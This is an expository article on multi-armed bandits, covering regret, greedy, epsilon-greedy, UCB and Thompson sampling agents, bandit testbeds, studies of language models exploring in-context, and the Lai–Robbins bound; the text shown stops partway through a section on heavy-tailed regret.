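# Multi-armed bandits as a minimal test of exploration, convergence and costly mistakes in learning agents

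## What is a multi-armed bandit, and how does an agent learn in one?

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent (a person or a program that makes decisions) repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions without knowing beforehand how rewarding each one is. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler who faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently can only find the best one by putting money into them. A news site faces the same problem when it has several headlines for one story and wants as many readers as possible to click.

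*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard version, in which an agent has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round, the agent pulls one arm and observes a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which the agent does not know, and each pull draws independently from it. In the simplest case, the Bernoulli bandit, each arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári) describes the problem as a game between a learner and an environment, and calls the number of rounds the horizon.

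The problem is difficult because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, not the rewards the other arms would have given. Slivkins contrasts this with investing, where someone who buys a single stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did, so the choice of stock doesn't affect what they can learn. But if the news site shows headline A to every visitor, it will never find out whether B would have drawn more clicks. To find out, it has to show B to some visitors, and if B turns out to be worse, it loses clicks on those visits. Exploration means pulling an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best on present evidence. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest form of the conflict between the two.

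Bandits belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, without being shown the correct action. Most reinforcement learning problems involve multiple states, which are the situations the agent can be in, such as positions in a chess game or a robot's locations in a building. In these problems, an action yields a reward and also moves the agent to a new state, so an action that earns no immediate reward may lead to a large one later. A bandit has only one state. After each pull, the agent faces the same arms with the same reward distributions, and only its knowledge has changed. If it knew the distributions, it could pull the best arm every time without planning ahead. McGill University's course slides *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026) accordingly introduce the bandit as the simplest reinforcement learning problem.

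Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, asked how to act on little data when the decision cannot wait for more. He considered a choice between two medical treatments with unknown success rates, and proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients that grows with the probability that it is the better one. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, put the question in its modern form. A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, receives one dollar for each head, and must choose which coin to toss each time to earn the most. Robbins pointed out that only the results of the tosses matter, and the player never has to say which coin is better.

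### Mean reward, gap and regret

To score an agent, researchers compare it with one that knew the best arm from the start. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, which is the average it would pay over a very long series of pulls, and $\mu^*$ for the highest mean among the K arms. The gap of an arm is the difference

$$\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a),$$

or what one pull of that arm costs on average. Regret is the total of these costs. If $a_t$ is the arm the agent pulls in round $t$, then

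$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

The formula for regret uses the arms' mean rewards rather than the rewards the agent happened to receive, so a lucky success on a bad arm does not lower regret. The agent cannot calculate its own regret, because it would need the means it is still trying to learn, but the experimenter who built the bandit can. Robbins already used a closely related measure, a player's average loss per toss from not knowing which coin is better.

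A second way of writing regret is often more useful. Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive it by sorting the rounds according to the arm pulled. Let $n_T(a)$ be the number of times the agent pulled arm $a$ in T rounds. These counts add up to T, so the first term of the formula can be split among the arms, and each arm is left with its gap times its count:

$$R(T) = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\, n_T(a).$$

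For example, a Bernoulli bandit might have three arms with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives gaps of 0, 0.2 and 0.6. If an agent pulls these arms 70, 20 and 10 times in 100 rounds, its regret is 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 10. It can expect 70 successes, compared with 80 if it had pulled only the best arm. The pull counts vary by chance from run to run, so researchers usually report regret as an average over many runs.

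### Four agents

A greedy agent pulls every arm once and from then on always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \bar\mu(a).$$

Here $\bar\mu(a)$ is the average reward received from arm $a$. After a pull with reward $r$, the agent adds one to the arm's count $n(a)$ and moves the average by $(r - \bar\mu(a))/n(a)$. The other averages do not change, so a greedy agent can get stuck on a worse arm. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulate a bandit with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a variant of the greedy agent that begins with an estimate of 0.5 for each arm. Suppose its first two pulls are both of the worst arm and both succeed. The estimate for that arm rises to 0.75 while the estimates for the two better arms remain at 0.5. More pulls bring the estimate down towards the true value of 0.7, which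 is still above 0.5, so the agent keeps pulling the worst arm. Over ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each, greedy agents did not always settle on the best arm. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which tests language models on bandits, calls a run a suffix failure if the agent never pulls the best arm again after a given round, and attributes such failures in the greedy agent to its complete lack of exploration.

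The simplest remedy is to add some randomness. An epsilon-greedy agent makes the greedy choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of the K arms uniformly at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it explores in about one round out of ten, so over a long run it tries every arm many times and its averages approach the true means. But it keeps exploring even after it has identified the best arm. In the bandit with means 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, this lowers its expected reward by about 0.027 per round, a tenth of the average gap.

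Robbins had found a way around this in 1952. He first examined a player who stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails. In the long run, this player loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents. The player's loss never falls to zero, because the player looks only at the last toss. Robbins then reserved some rounds in advance for each coin and spaced them further and further apart. In all other rounds, the player tosses the coin with the higher average. The reserved rounds never end, so both averages converge to their true values, and they become so rare that the loss they cause per toss falls to zero. An epsilon-greedy agent gets a similar effect if $\varepsilon$ falls over time. Slivkins analyses a version in which $\varepsilon$ falls roughly as $t^{-1/3}$.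 Ignoring factors that change more slowly, that means one pull in ten is exploratory by round 1,000.

Random exploration is still indiscriminate. It sends as many pulls to an arm that is almost certainly bad as to one about which the agent knows next to nothing. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, directs exploration to where the evidence is thin. The agent pulls each arm once and then, in every round, pulls the arm with the highest value of

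$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}}.$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls other arms, because $t$ keeps increasing and $n(a)$ does not. An arm can therefore have a high score because its past rewards were high or because the agent has rarely tried it.

The reason for the bonus's form is easiest to see in the version that uses the horizon $T$ in place of $t$. With that bonus, a standard inequality for averages (Hoeffding's) implies that an arm's true mean almost never differs from its observed average by more than the bonus. Suppose this holds for all arms and the agent pulls a bad arm $a$. The score of $a$ must be at least as high as the best arm's score, which is at least $\mu^*$. But the score of $a$ exceeds its true mean by at most two bonuses, so its gap is at most two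 bonuses. Slivkins concludes from this that an arm the agent has pulled many times cannot be very bad. Rearranging the inequality shows that the agent pulls a bad arm at most about $8 \ln T / \Delta(a)^2$ times. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds, this limit is roughly 150 pulls for an arm with a gap of 0.6. For a gap of 0.2, the limit is more than 1,000 pulls, so it has no effect at that horizon.

In practice this bonus is often larger than necessary. *Can large language models explore in-context?* sets the constant in its bonus to 1, a heuristic choice that had performed well in earlier experiments. Two agents called UCB may therefore explore by quite different amounts.

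Thompson sampling, the fourth agent, descends from the 1933 proposal. It stores a whole probability distribution for each arm, called its belief about that arm's success probability. For Bernoulli rewards the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. As *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out the procedure, each arm starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability as equally plausible. Each round then has three steps:

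1. For every arm, draw a random value $\theta_a$ from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_a, \beta_a)$.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that arm's $\alpha$ after a success, or to its $\beta$ after a failure.

As evidence on an arm accumulates, its curve narrows and the draws cluster around its mean. An arm with little evidence has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets pulled. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 pulls of one arm, 400 in 1,000 of another, and 2 in 5 of a third. A greedy agent would pull the first arm and very probably keep pulling it. An epsilon-greedy agent would explore the second arm as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best of the three, given the evidence and the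 starting beliefs. Here those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, tested the idea by hand with a box made from a cardboard lid, in which he shuffled shiny and dulled ball bearings and let them roll into a line. He chose the treatment for each imaginary patient from the number of balls of each kind and their order, which reproduced the probability that one treatment was better than the other. In one set of four runs, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. Out of 40 trials, the box assigned 5, 9, 7 and 5 to the treatment that always failed. Thompson also extended the scheme to more than two treatments by multiplying the pairwise probabilities, but conceded that the product was no longer the probability of being the best. Drawing one value per arm and choosing the arm with the highest value avoids this problem.

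### Eight rounds by hand

The bandit with success probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 is small enough to work through by hand. The outcomes are fixed in advance so that each arm gives two agents the same sequence of rewards. The first three pulls of arm 1 yield 0, 1, 1; the first six of arm 2 yield 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1; and the first two of arm 3 yield 0, 0. Both agents try each arm once, in order, and break ties in favour of the lower-numbered arm. The table shows the figures each agent uses to choose an arm, with the reward in brackets.

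| Round | Greedy: averages of arms 1, 2, 3 | Greedy pulls | UCB: scores of arms 1, 2, 3 | UCB pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | arm 1 (0) | – | arm 1 (0) |
| 2 | – | arm 2 (1) | – | arm 2 (1) |
| 3 | – | arm 3 (0) | – | arm 3 (0) |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | arm 2 (1) | 1.67, 2.67, 1.67 | arm 2 (1) |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | arm 2 (0) | 1.79, 2.27, 1.79 | arm 2 (0) |
| 6 | 0, 0.67, 0 | arm 2 (1) | 1.89, 1.76, 1.89 | arm 1 (1) |
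| 7 | 0, 0.75, 0 | arm 2 (0) | 1.89, 1.81, 1.97 | arm 3 (0) |
| 8 | 0, 0.60, 0 | arm 2 (1) | 1.94, 1.84, 1.44 | arm 1 (1) |

The greedy and UCB agents first choose different arms in round 6. By then, arm 2 has succeeded in two of three pulls and arm 1 has failed in its only pull, so the greedy agent stays with arm 2. UCB treats a single failure as weak evidence, so arm 1 still has a bonus of 1.89, while arm 2's has dropped to 1.09. This difference is larger than arm 2's lead in average reward, so the UCB agent returns to arm 1 and gets its first success there.

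After eight rounds, each agent has four successes and a regret of 1.8. The greedy agent's regret comes mostly from many pulls of a middling arm, and UCB's mostly from two pulls of a bad one. Their results will differ in later rounds because the greedy agent will never pull arm 1 again. Its average for arm 1 is stuck at 0, and its average for arm 2 can never fall back to 0 after a success. By round 1,000 its regret will be about 200. With these three arms, the opening pulls alone shut the greedy agent out of the best arm in about 14% of runs, whenever arm 1 fails on its first pull and at least one of the others succeeds.

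The two agents that use chance could still have pulled arm 1. Given the same results from the first three rounds, an epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ pulls arm 1 in round 4 with a probability of about 3%. A Thompson sampling agent would have the distributions Beta(1, 2), Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) for the three arms. It pulls the arm with the highest draw, which is arm 1 with a probability of 2/15, or about 13%.

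### Contextual and structured bandits

In a contextual bandit, the agent receives some information, called the context, before each pull, and the best arm may depend on it. On the news site, the context could be the visitor's location. The agent therefore has to learn a policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, rather than look for one best arm as in the basic problem.

In a structured bandit, the mean rewards follow a known kind of pattern, such as a linear function of measurable features of the arms, so pulling one arm also gives information about others. If the pattern holds, an agent that uses it can handle far more arms than it could try one by one.

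## Why test learning agents in so simple a setting?

When an agent does badly at a complex task, the reason is often hard to find. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a developer who thinks that better exploration will help an agent with some large problem, changes the agent, and sees no improvement. The new agent may still explore badly, or exploration may never have been the obstacle. Further runs may take days and cost thousands of dollars without showing which explanation is right. The paper proposes a set of small diagnostic tasks, which it compares to the unit tests programmers use to check one part of a program at a time.

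A bandit can serve as the unit test for exploration. Osband and colleagues list three things an efficient reinforcement learning agent must do: generalise from the data it collects, explore, and allow for consequences beyond the next step. The basic bandit requires only exploration. Its arms share no features to generalise from, and with a single state, no pull affects which rewards are on offer later, so poor planning can't explain why an agent keeps pulling a bad arm. There is also no credit assignment, according to McGill University's slides, so the agent never has to work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward.

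The experimenter also knows the best arm and can therefore calculate regret exactly. On a real news site, nobody knows a headline's true click rate, so a researcher could only estimate how many clicks an agent lost.

Researchers can compare a new agent's regret with that of established algorithms. UCB and Thompson sampling are known to work and the greedy agent is known to fail, so a researcher can see which of them the new agent resembles. In the worst case, no algorithm can keep regret below some constant times $\sqrt{KT}$, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* notes that UCB and Thompson sampling come close, with regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. Over short runs, though, such guarantees are nearly uninformative. With $K=5$ arms, $T=100$ rounds and a gap of 0.2, $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ is about 48 before any constant, while an agent that never pulls the best arm has a regret of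 only 20. Short tests therefore need simulated baselines. Kuleshov and Precup (2000), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, observed that experimental confirmation was scarce even for algorithms with well-understood theory.

In *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain that bandits give immediate feedback, which allows simpler algorithms and less computation than problems with many states. They add that recommendation and advertising systems already run on bandit algorithms, so the setting also has practical uses.

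### The ten-armed testbed

The best-known bandit test comes from the second chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which the McGill slides follow. It uses 2,000 randomly generated ten-armed bandits. Each arm's mean reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each pull returns that mean plus normal noise, also with variance 1, so rewards can be negative and the noise in one reward is as large as the typical spread between the arms' means. An agent plays each bandit for 1,000 rounds, with no memory of the others.

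For each round, the textbook plots the average reward and the percentage of runs in which the agent pulled the best arm. A single reward is weak evidence of how well the agent performs, but an average over 2,000 runs has a standard error of only about 0.03.

The main comparison is between a greedy agent and two epsilon-greedy agents, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and 0.1. All three start with an estimate of 0 for every arm instead of trying each arm once. The greedy agent improves slightly faster at first, then levels off at a reward of about 1 per round, when the best possible is about 1.55. It finds the best arm in only about a third of the bandits. In the others, its first samples of the best arm gave low rewards and it never tried that arm again.

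The agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ usually finds the best arm sooner than the one with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but it can't pull that arm in more than 91% of rounds, because a tenth of its choices are random and only one in ten of those lands on the best of the ten arms. The limit for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 99.1%. A random pull earns 0 on average in this testbed, so once both agents have identified the best arm, the first earns about 1.4 per round and the second about 1.53. The first agent therefore tends to score higher in a short test, but the second overtakes it if the test runs long enough.

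Starting estimates also affect exploration. If the greedy agent begins with an estimate of 5 for every arm, far above any likely mean, each reward lowers its estimate for the arm it just tried, so it switches to another. It tries every arm several times without making any random choices.

### The bandits in bsuite

Osband and colleagues built their collection, called bsuite, at DeepMind. Its simplest bandit has no noise. The agent gets 10,000 pulls, the test repeats with 20 random seeds, and the score rescales regret so that random choice gets 0 and perfect play gets 1. They class this task as "basic", a check of the competence they expect from any general agent, and keep the exploration category for multi-step problems. That makes sense, since one pull of each arm reveals its exact reward, and a greedy agent that has tried every arm once will then always choose the best one.

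Two variants make the task harder. One adds normal noise at five levels, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 10. At the highest level, an agent needs about 800 pulls of each of two arms whose means are one point apart before the difference between their averages reaches two standard errors. The other variant multiplies all rewards by a factor between 0.01 and 100. The best arm stays the same, but an agent with settings tuned to one size of reward may perform poorly. For example, UCB with a bonus meant for rewards between 0 and 1 would behave almost greedily if rewards were a hundred times larger.

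Running the entire suite with DQN, a neural-network agent known for learning Atari games, cost less than six dollars at 2019 prices. DeepMind has since archived the code, which was last changed in April 2024 according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### What success and failure imply

*Can large language models explore in-context?* calls the ability to solve bandits a prerequisite for harder reinforcement learning tasks. A general learner can learn in any environment, including one with a single state, so an agent that fails on bandits is not a general learner. If an agent gives up on the best of five arms whose odds never change, there is little reason to trust it to explore among thousands of options when rewards arrive late.

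A bandit can expose a weak agent, but doing well on one doesn't show that an agent can explore in harder settings. In bsuite, DQN does well on the basic tasks, which include the bandit, and extremely poorly on the exploration tasks. It takes a random action 5% of the time, which is enough to sample a handful of arms but not to find a reward that depends on a long sequence of correct moves.

Calling success in a bandit a "prerequisite" for harder tasks is a little too strong. Some complex tasks need hardly any exploration, because rewards are frequent or the agent already knows a good deal, and DQN learned many Atari games despite exploring crudely. Failure in a bandit is evidence against using an agent where it must learn by trial and error, but it doesn't show that the agent will fail at every harder task.

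An agent can also pass a bandit test without exploring beyond its first pull of each arm. Suppose two arms have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a greedy agent tries each once. If the better arm succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the agent stays with the better arm for good, so it passes at least 64% of the time. Fixes that work in a bandit may also not carry over to other settings. A program that gives a language model each arm's average reward may help it in a simple bandit, but in a contextual bandit with many contexts, the average for an arm in a given context may rest on only a few pulls.

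A language model can do badly on a bandit task for reasons unrelated to exploration. It chooses an arm by writing text, which another program must convert into a choice. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, point out that classical algorithms act on the arms directly, while a model may produce a malformed answer or an invalid action. If the program replaces these replies with a random arm, the model can appear to explore too much, and if it repeats the previous arm, the model can appear to explore too little. It is safer to count invalid replies separately.

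The agent may also have misunderstood the task. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compares two wordings of the goal in a prompt. One told the model to maximise total reward by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success, and the other told it to maximise total reward by finding out which arm that was. The second wording improved exploration significantly. Sasso and colleagues conclude that models do not infer the need to explore unless told. But the first wording could also suggest that the model should already know the best arm, and a model that reads it that way may guess an arm and keep pulling it.

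A control run can help tell these explanations apart. The experimenter can state the true success probabilities in the prompt, or remove the noise as in bsuite's basic bandit. If the agent still misses the best arm, it has some other problem, and its failure in the noisy version is not evidence about exploration.

### What makes a bandit hard

Four quantities set the difficulty: the number of arms K, the gap, the noise and the horizon. Suppose an agent has pulled each of two arms $n$ times, and single rewards have variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. For the gap $\Delta$ to be twice as large as this error, the agent needs

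$$n \approx \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

pulls of each arm, or about $8K\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ rounds if it samples all K arms equally. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds, as does doubling the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the number of arms only doubles it.

The table shows the results of this rule for the testbed and for the two bandits in *Can large language models explore in-context?*. In the hard bandit, the best arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. In the easy one, the best arm succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other three with probability 0.25. For the testbed, the gap is the average difference between the best arm and the second best.

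| Bandit | Arms | Gap | Variance of one reward | Rounds needed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 24 | 100 |
| Hard | 5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 240 | 100 |
| Ten-armed testbed | 10 | 0.54 | 1 | 270 | 1,000 |

A good algorithm needs fewer rounds than this because it soon stops pulling the worst arms. But the run on the hard bandit ends long before equal sampling could identify the best arm, so even UCB is still learning at the end. On the easy bandit, equal sampling needs only a quarter of the rounds.

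A very small gap makes the best arm hard to find, but each mistake then adds little regret. With a gap of 0.01, an agent that chooses the wrong arm in all 100 rounds has a regret of 1. The bandits that cause the most regret have a gap on the order of $\sqrt{K/T}$, which is 0.22 for $K = 5$ arms and $T = 100$ rounds. The hard bandit's gap is close to this.

Sasso and colleagues tested agents both on bandits with random gaps between the best arm's success probability and the second best's, and on bandits with fixed gaps. For bandits with three and five arms, they drew every success probability uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes it harder to tune an agent to one particular bandit. The gap then averages 0.25 with three arms and 0.17 with five, but some draws are trivial and others almost impossible. They also ran two-armed bandits with gaps fixed at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to show at what point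 an agent starts to fail.

### How many runs a comparison needs

On the hard bandit with 100 rounds, an agent that always pulls the best arm earns 60 on average. One that chooses at random averages 44, because its mean success probability is (0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.44. The standard deviation of a run's total reward is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 4.9$ for the first agent and 5.0 for the second, so a few runs are enough to tell them apart.

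Agents worth comparing are usually much closer in performance. Suppose one pulls the best arm in 60% of rounds and another in 50%, so they earn 52 and 50 on average. After ten runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/10} \approx 2.2$, larger than the true difference of 2. The worse agent will have the higher average in nearly one comparison in five, and a significance test at the usual 5% level will detect the difference only about one time in seven.

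To detect a difference of $d$ in expected reward with a probability of 80%, a researcher needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 5^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{392}{d^2}$$

runs of each agent, where 1.96 belongs to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80%.

| Share of rounds on the best arm | Expected rewards | Runs per agent | Pulls for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 20% | 60 and 44 | 2 | 400 |
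| 70% and 50% | 54 and 50 | 25 | 5,000 |
| 60% and 50% | 52 and 50 | 98 | 19,600 |
| 55% and 50% | 51 and 50 | 392 | 78,400 |

These figures hold only if an agent behaves much the same way in every run, which greedy agents don't. An agent that settles on the best arm in half its runs and a bad arm in the other half also earns 50 on average, but with a standard deviation of 11. Comparing it with a steady agent that earns 54 takes 73 runs of each agent instead of 25.

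*Can large language models explore in-context?* ran its classical baselines 1,000 times each on this bandit. Median rewards work out at about 51 for UCB, one of the best algorithms, and 48 for the greedy agent, a known failure. Ten runs of each would usually be too few to detect that difference. The two are far easier to tell apart by suffix failures, which are runs where the agent never pulls the best arm in the second half. These made up 48% of the greedy agent's runs and 2% of UCB's. The researchers relied on measures like this for language models because reward was too noisy at the 10 or 20 runs they could afford.

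One can reduce noise in tests of a classical algorithm by running it a few thousand more times. With a language model, every pull is a paid query, and a test with N runs of T pulls takes N × T queries for each prompt design and each bandit. The same researchers sent about 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5 to cover 48 combinations of prompt and settings. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so they cut its main test to ten combinations with ten runs each. Giving all 48 combinations the 98 runs from the table would take 470,400 queries on a single bandit.

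Longer runs make the differences larger, but they also cost more. In runs of 500 rounds with the same gap of 0.2, Gurjar and colleagues found an average regret of 17.6 for UCB and 48.5 for the greedy agent. If each prompt lists every earlier result, the prompts contain 4,950 past results in total over 100 rounds and 124,750 over 500. Providers charge by the amount of text, so five times the rounds can cost about 25 times as much. Gurjar and colleagues ran their classical agents 1,000 times and their language-model agents 20 times.

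Experimenters can reduce noise without extra runs by comparing agents by regret instead of reward, since regret leaves out the luck of individual pulls. For an agent that independently has a 60% chance of choosing the best arm in each round, this cuts the standard deviation of a run's score from 5 to 1. For an agent that sticks to a single arm, the standard deviation only falls from 11 to 10, so more runs are still needed.

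## What does regret measure, and what does its average hide?

Regret adds up an agent's losses over a run, so it can rise or stay level but never fall. A regret of 50 after 1,000 rounds could come from an agent that made all its mistakes in the first 200 rounds, or from one that still loses 0.05 in every round. After 10,000 rounds the two will be far apart. Theorists therefore study how expected regret, the average over all possible runs, grows with the horizon. (Simple regret, a separate measure, counts only the gap of the one arm an agent would recommend at the end.)

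### How fast regret grows

Linear expected regret grows in proportion to T, so the agent's average loss per round never falls to zero. In the bandit with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, an epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ still loses about 0.027 per round after it has identified the best arm. A greedy agent loses nothing more once it has settled on the best arm. But in about 14% of runs, it never chooses that arm again after the opening pulls, and it then loses at least 0.2 per round. Averaged over all runs, this loss is also at least 0.027 per round. Average regret grows linearly for both agents, although the epsilon-greedy agent makes occasional mistakes in every run and the greedy agent makes a permanent mistake in some runs.

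When regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the loss per round shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. With logarithmic regret it shrinks much faster, and each tenfold increase in the horizon adds the same amount to the total. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies linear regret by 1,000 and square-root regret by about 32, but only doubles logarithmic regret. Regret can also grow at rates in between. For example, if an epsilon-greedy agent lowers $\varepsilon$ like $t^{-1/3}$, its random pulls alone contribute regret proportional to $T^{2/3}$.

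An experimenter can estimate how fast regret grows by comparing average regret at T and 2T rounds. Linear regret doubles, square-root regret rises by 41%, and logarithmic regret rises by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on T. This only works on long runs, because at the start even a good agent pulls all arms about equally often, and its regret grows linearly until it has enough evidence to favour one.

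### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that an agent's regret must grow at least logarithmically if the agent has to do well on a whole class of bandits, and they found the smallest possible multiple of $\ln T$. Fan and Glynn (2021) set out the conditions in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*. The rewards must come from a known family in which the mean determines the whole distribution, such as 0/1 rewards or normal rewards with a known variance. The agent must also be consistent, which means that on every bandit in the family, the expected number of pulls of each worse arm grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$. Without consistency the bound would be false, because an agent that always pulls arm 1 has no regret on bandits where arm 1 is best.

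For a consistent agent and any arm $a$ that is not the best,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[n_T(a)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d(\mu(a),\mu^*)}.$$

Here $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pull provides, on average, that an arm's mean is $\mu(a)$ and not $\mu^*$. For 0/1 rewards it is

$$d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Multiplying each arm's minimum number of pulls by its gap and adding up gives the bound on regret.

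The hard bandit from the last section, with one arm at 0.6 and four at 0.4, illustrates the idea of the proof. The divergence $d(0.4, 0.6)$ is about 0.081. Suppose an agent pulls one of the 0.4 arms only $n$ times in $T$ rounds. Now imagine a second bandit, identical except that this arm succeeds with a probability just above 0.6, which makes it the best. The agent can distinguish the two bandits only by that arm's rewards. A record of $n$ pulls that is typical of the first bandit is about $e^{-nd}$ times as likely in the second. If $n$ is 10% smaller than $\ln T/d$, this factor is $T^{-0.9}$. So in the second bandit, there is a probability of about $T^{-0.9}$ that the agent neglects the best arm for nearly the whole run. Each such run contains nearly $T$ wrong pulls, so the expected number of wrong pulls is about $T^{0.1}$, which is a power of $T$, and the agent isn't consistent. To be consistent,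 it has to pull the arm at least about $\ln T/d$ times.

Mathematicians call this step a change of measure because it involves calculating the probability of the same events under a different bandit. Fan and Glynn use it in their own proof of the bound and in their results on disastrous runs.

On the hard bandit, the formula requires $1/0.081 \approx 12.3$ pulls of each worse arm for every unit of $\ln T$. At T = 1,000, $\ln T$ is 6.9, which gives 85 pulls of each worse arm, 341 across all four, and a regret of 68. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons. Its last two columns show $\sqrt{KT}$, which appears in the worst-case bound, and the regret of an agent that never pulls the best arm.

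| Horizon T | Pulls of the four worse arms, by the formula | Regret, by the formula | $\sqrt{KT}$ | Regret if the agent never pulls the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 227 | 45 | 22 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 341 | 68 | 71 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 454 | 91 | 224 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 568 | 114 | 707 | 20,000 |

At T = 100 the formula gives 227 pulls of the worse arms, though the run has only 100 rounds, and a regret more than twice the largest possible. The number of pulls it gives continues to exceed the number of rounds until T reaches about 280. The theorem still holds, because it only describes the limit of a ratio as T grows without end. An agent that pulled each worse arm $12.3 \times (\ln T - 4)$ times would also satisfy it, because the 4 becomes negligible next to $\ln T$ in the limit. At T = 100 that agent would pull each worse arm only seven or eight times.

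The bound therefore cannot serve as a benchmark for short runs. On this bandit, UCB's median reward after 100 rounds was 51, against a possible 60, which is a regret of about 9. That is a fifth of the supposed minimum, but the comparison does not show whether UCB performed well.

### The worst case

The Lai–Robbins bound applies to a fixed bandit as the horizon grows. The worst-case bound instead describes how much regret an agent can suffer on the least favourable bandit at a fixed horizon. This regret is a constant times $\sqrt{KT}$, which *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) treats as the optimal order, apart from logarithmic factors.

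Regret is highest when the gap is about $\sqrt{K/T}$, which T rounds are barely enough to detect. The agent may then lose that much in most of the T rounds, which adds up to about $\sqrt{KT}$.

UCB has logarithmic regret on every fixed bandit and, up to a logarithmic factor, square-root regret in the worst case. These are compatible because the multiple of $\ln T$ depends on the gap $\Delta$. For normal rewards with variance 1, the lowest possible regret from one worse arm is $(2/\Delta)\ln T$ in the limit of large $T$, which grows without bound as the gap closes. A smaller gap also requires a longer run before the logarithmic formula applies. A claim of "logarithmic regret" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the sizes of the gaps.

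### Why well-tuned agents sometimes fail badly

All these results concern expected regret. Fan and Glynn asked how regret varies from run to run for algorithms they call optimized, meaning those that reach the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. Their examples include Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that uses the divergence $d$ in place of a fixed bonus. KL-UCB scores each arm by the highest mean $q$ for which $n(a)\, d(\bar\mu(a), q)$ is at most $\ln t$, which is roughly the highest mean that is still plausible given the arm's rewards so far.

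In a typical run these algorithms behave well. With normal rewards, two arms and a gap of 0.5, formulas that Fan and Glynn quote from their earlier work give a regret of about 37 at T = 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 17. But a small share of runs go far worse than this bell curve would suggest. For normal rewards and many other continuous distributions, they prove that

$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

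for large $x$, up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation concerns the exponent, so the true probability may differ by a factor that changes more slowly than any power of $x$. Making a disaster ten times as large makes it only about ten times as rare. Under a normal distribution, the probability would fall by many orders of magnitude.

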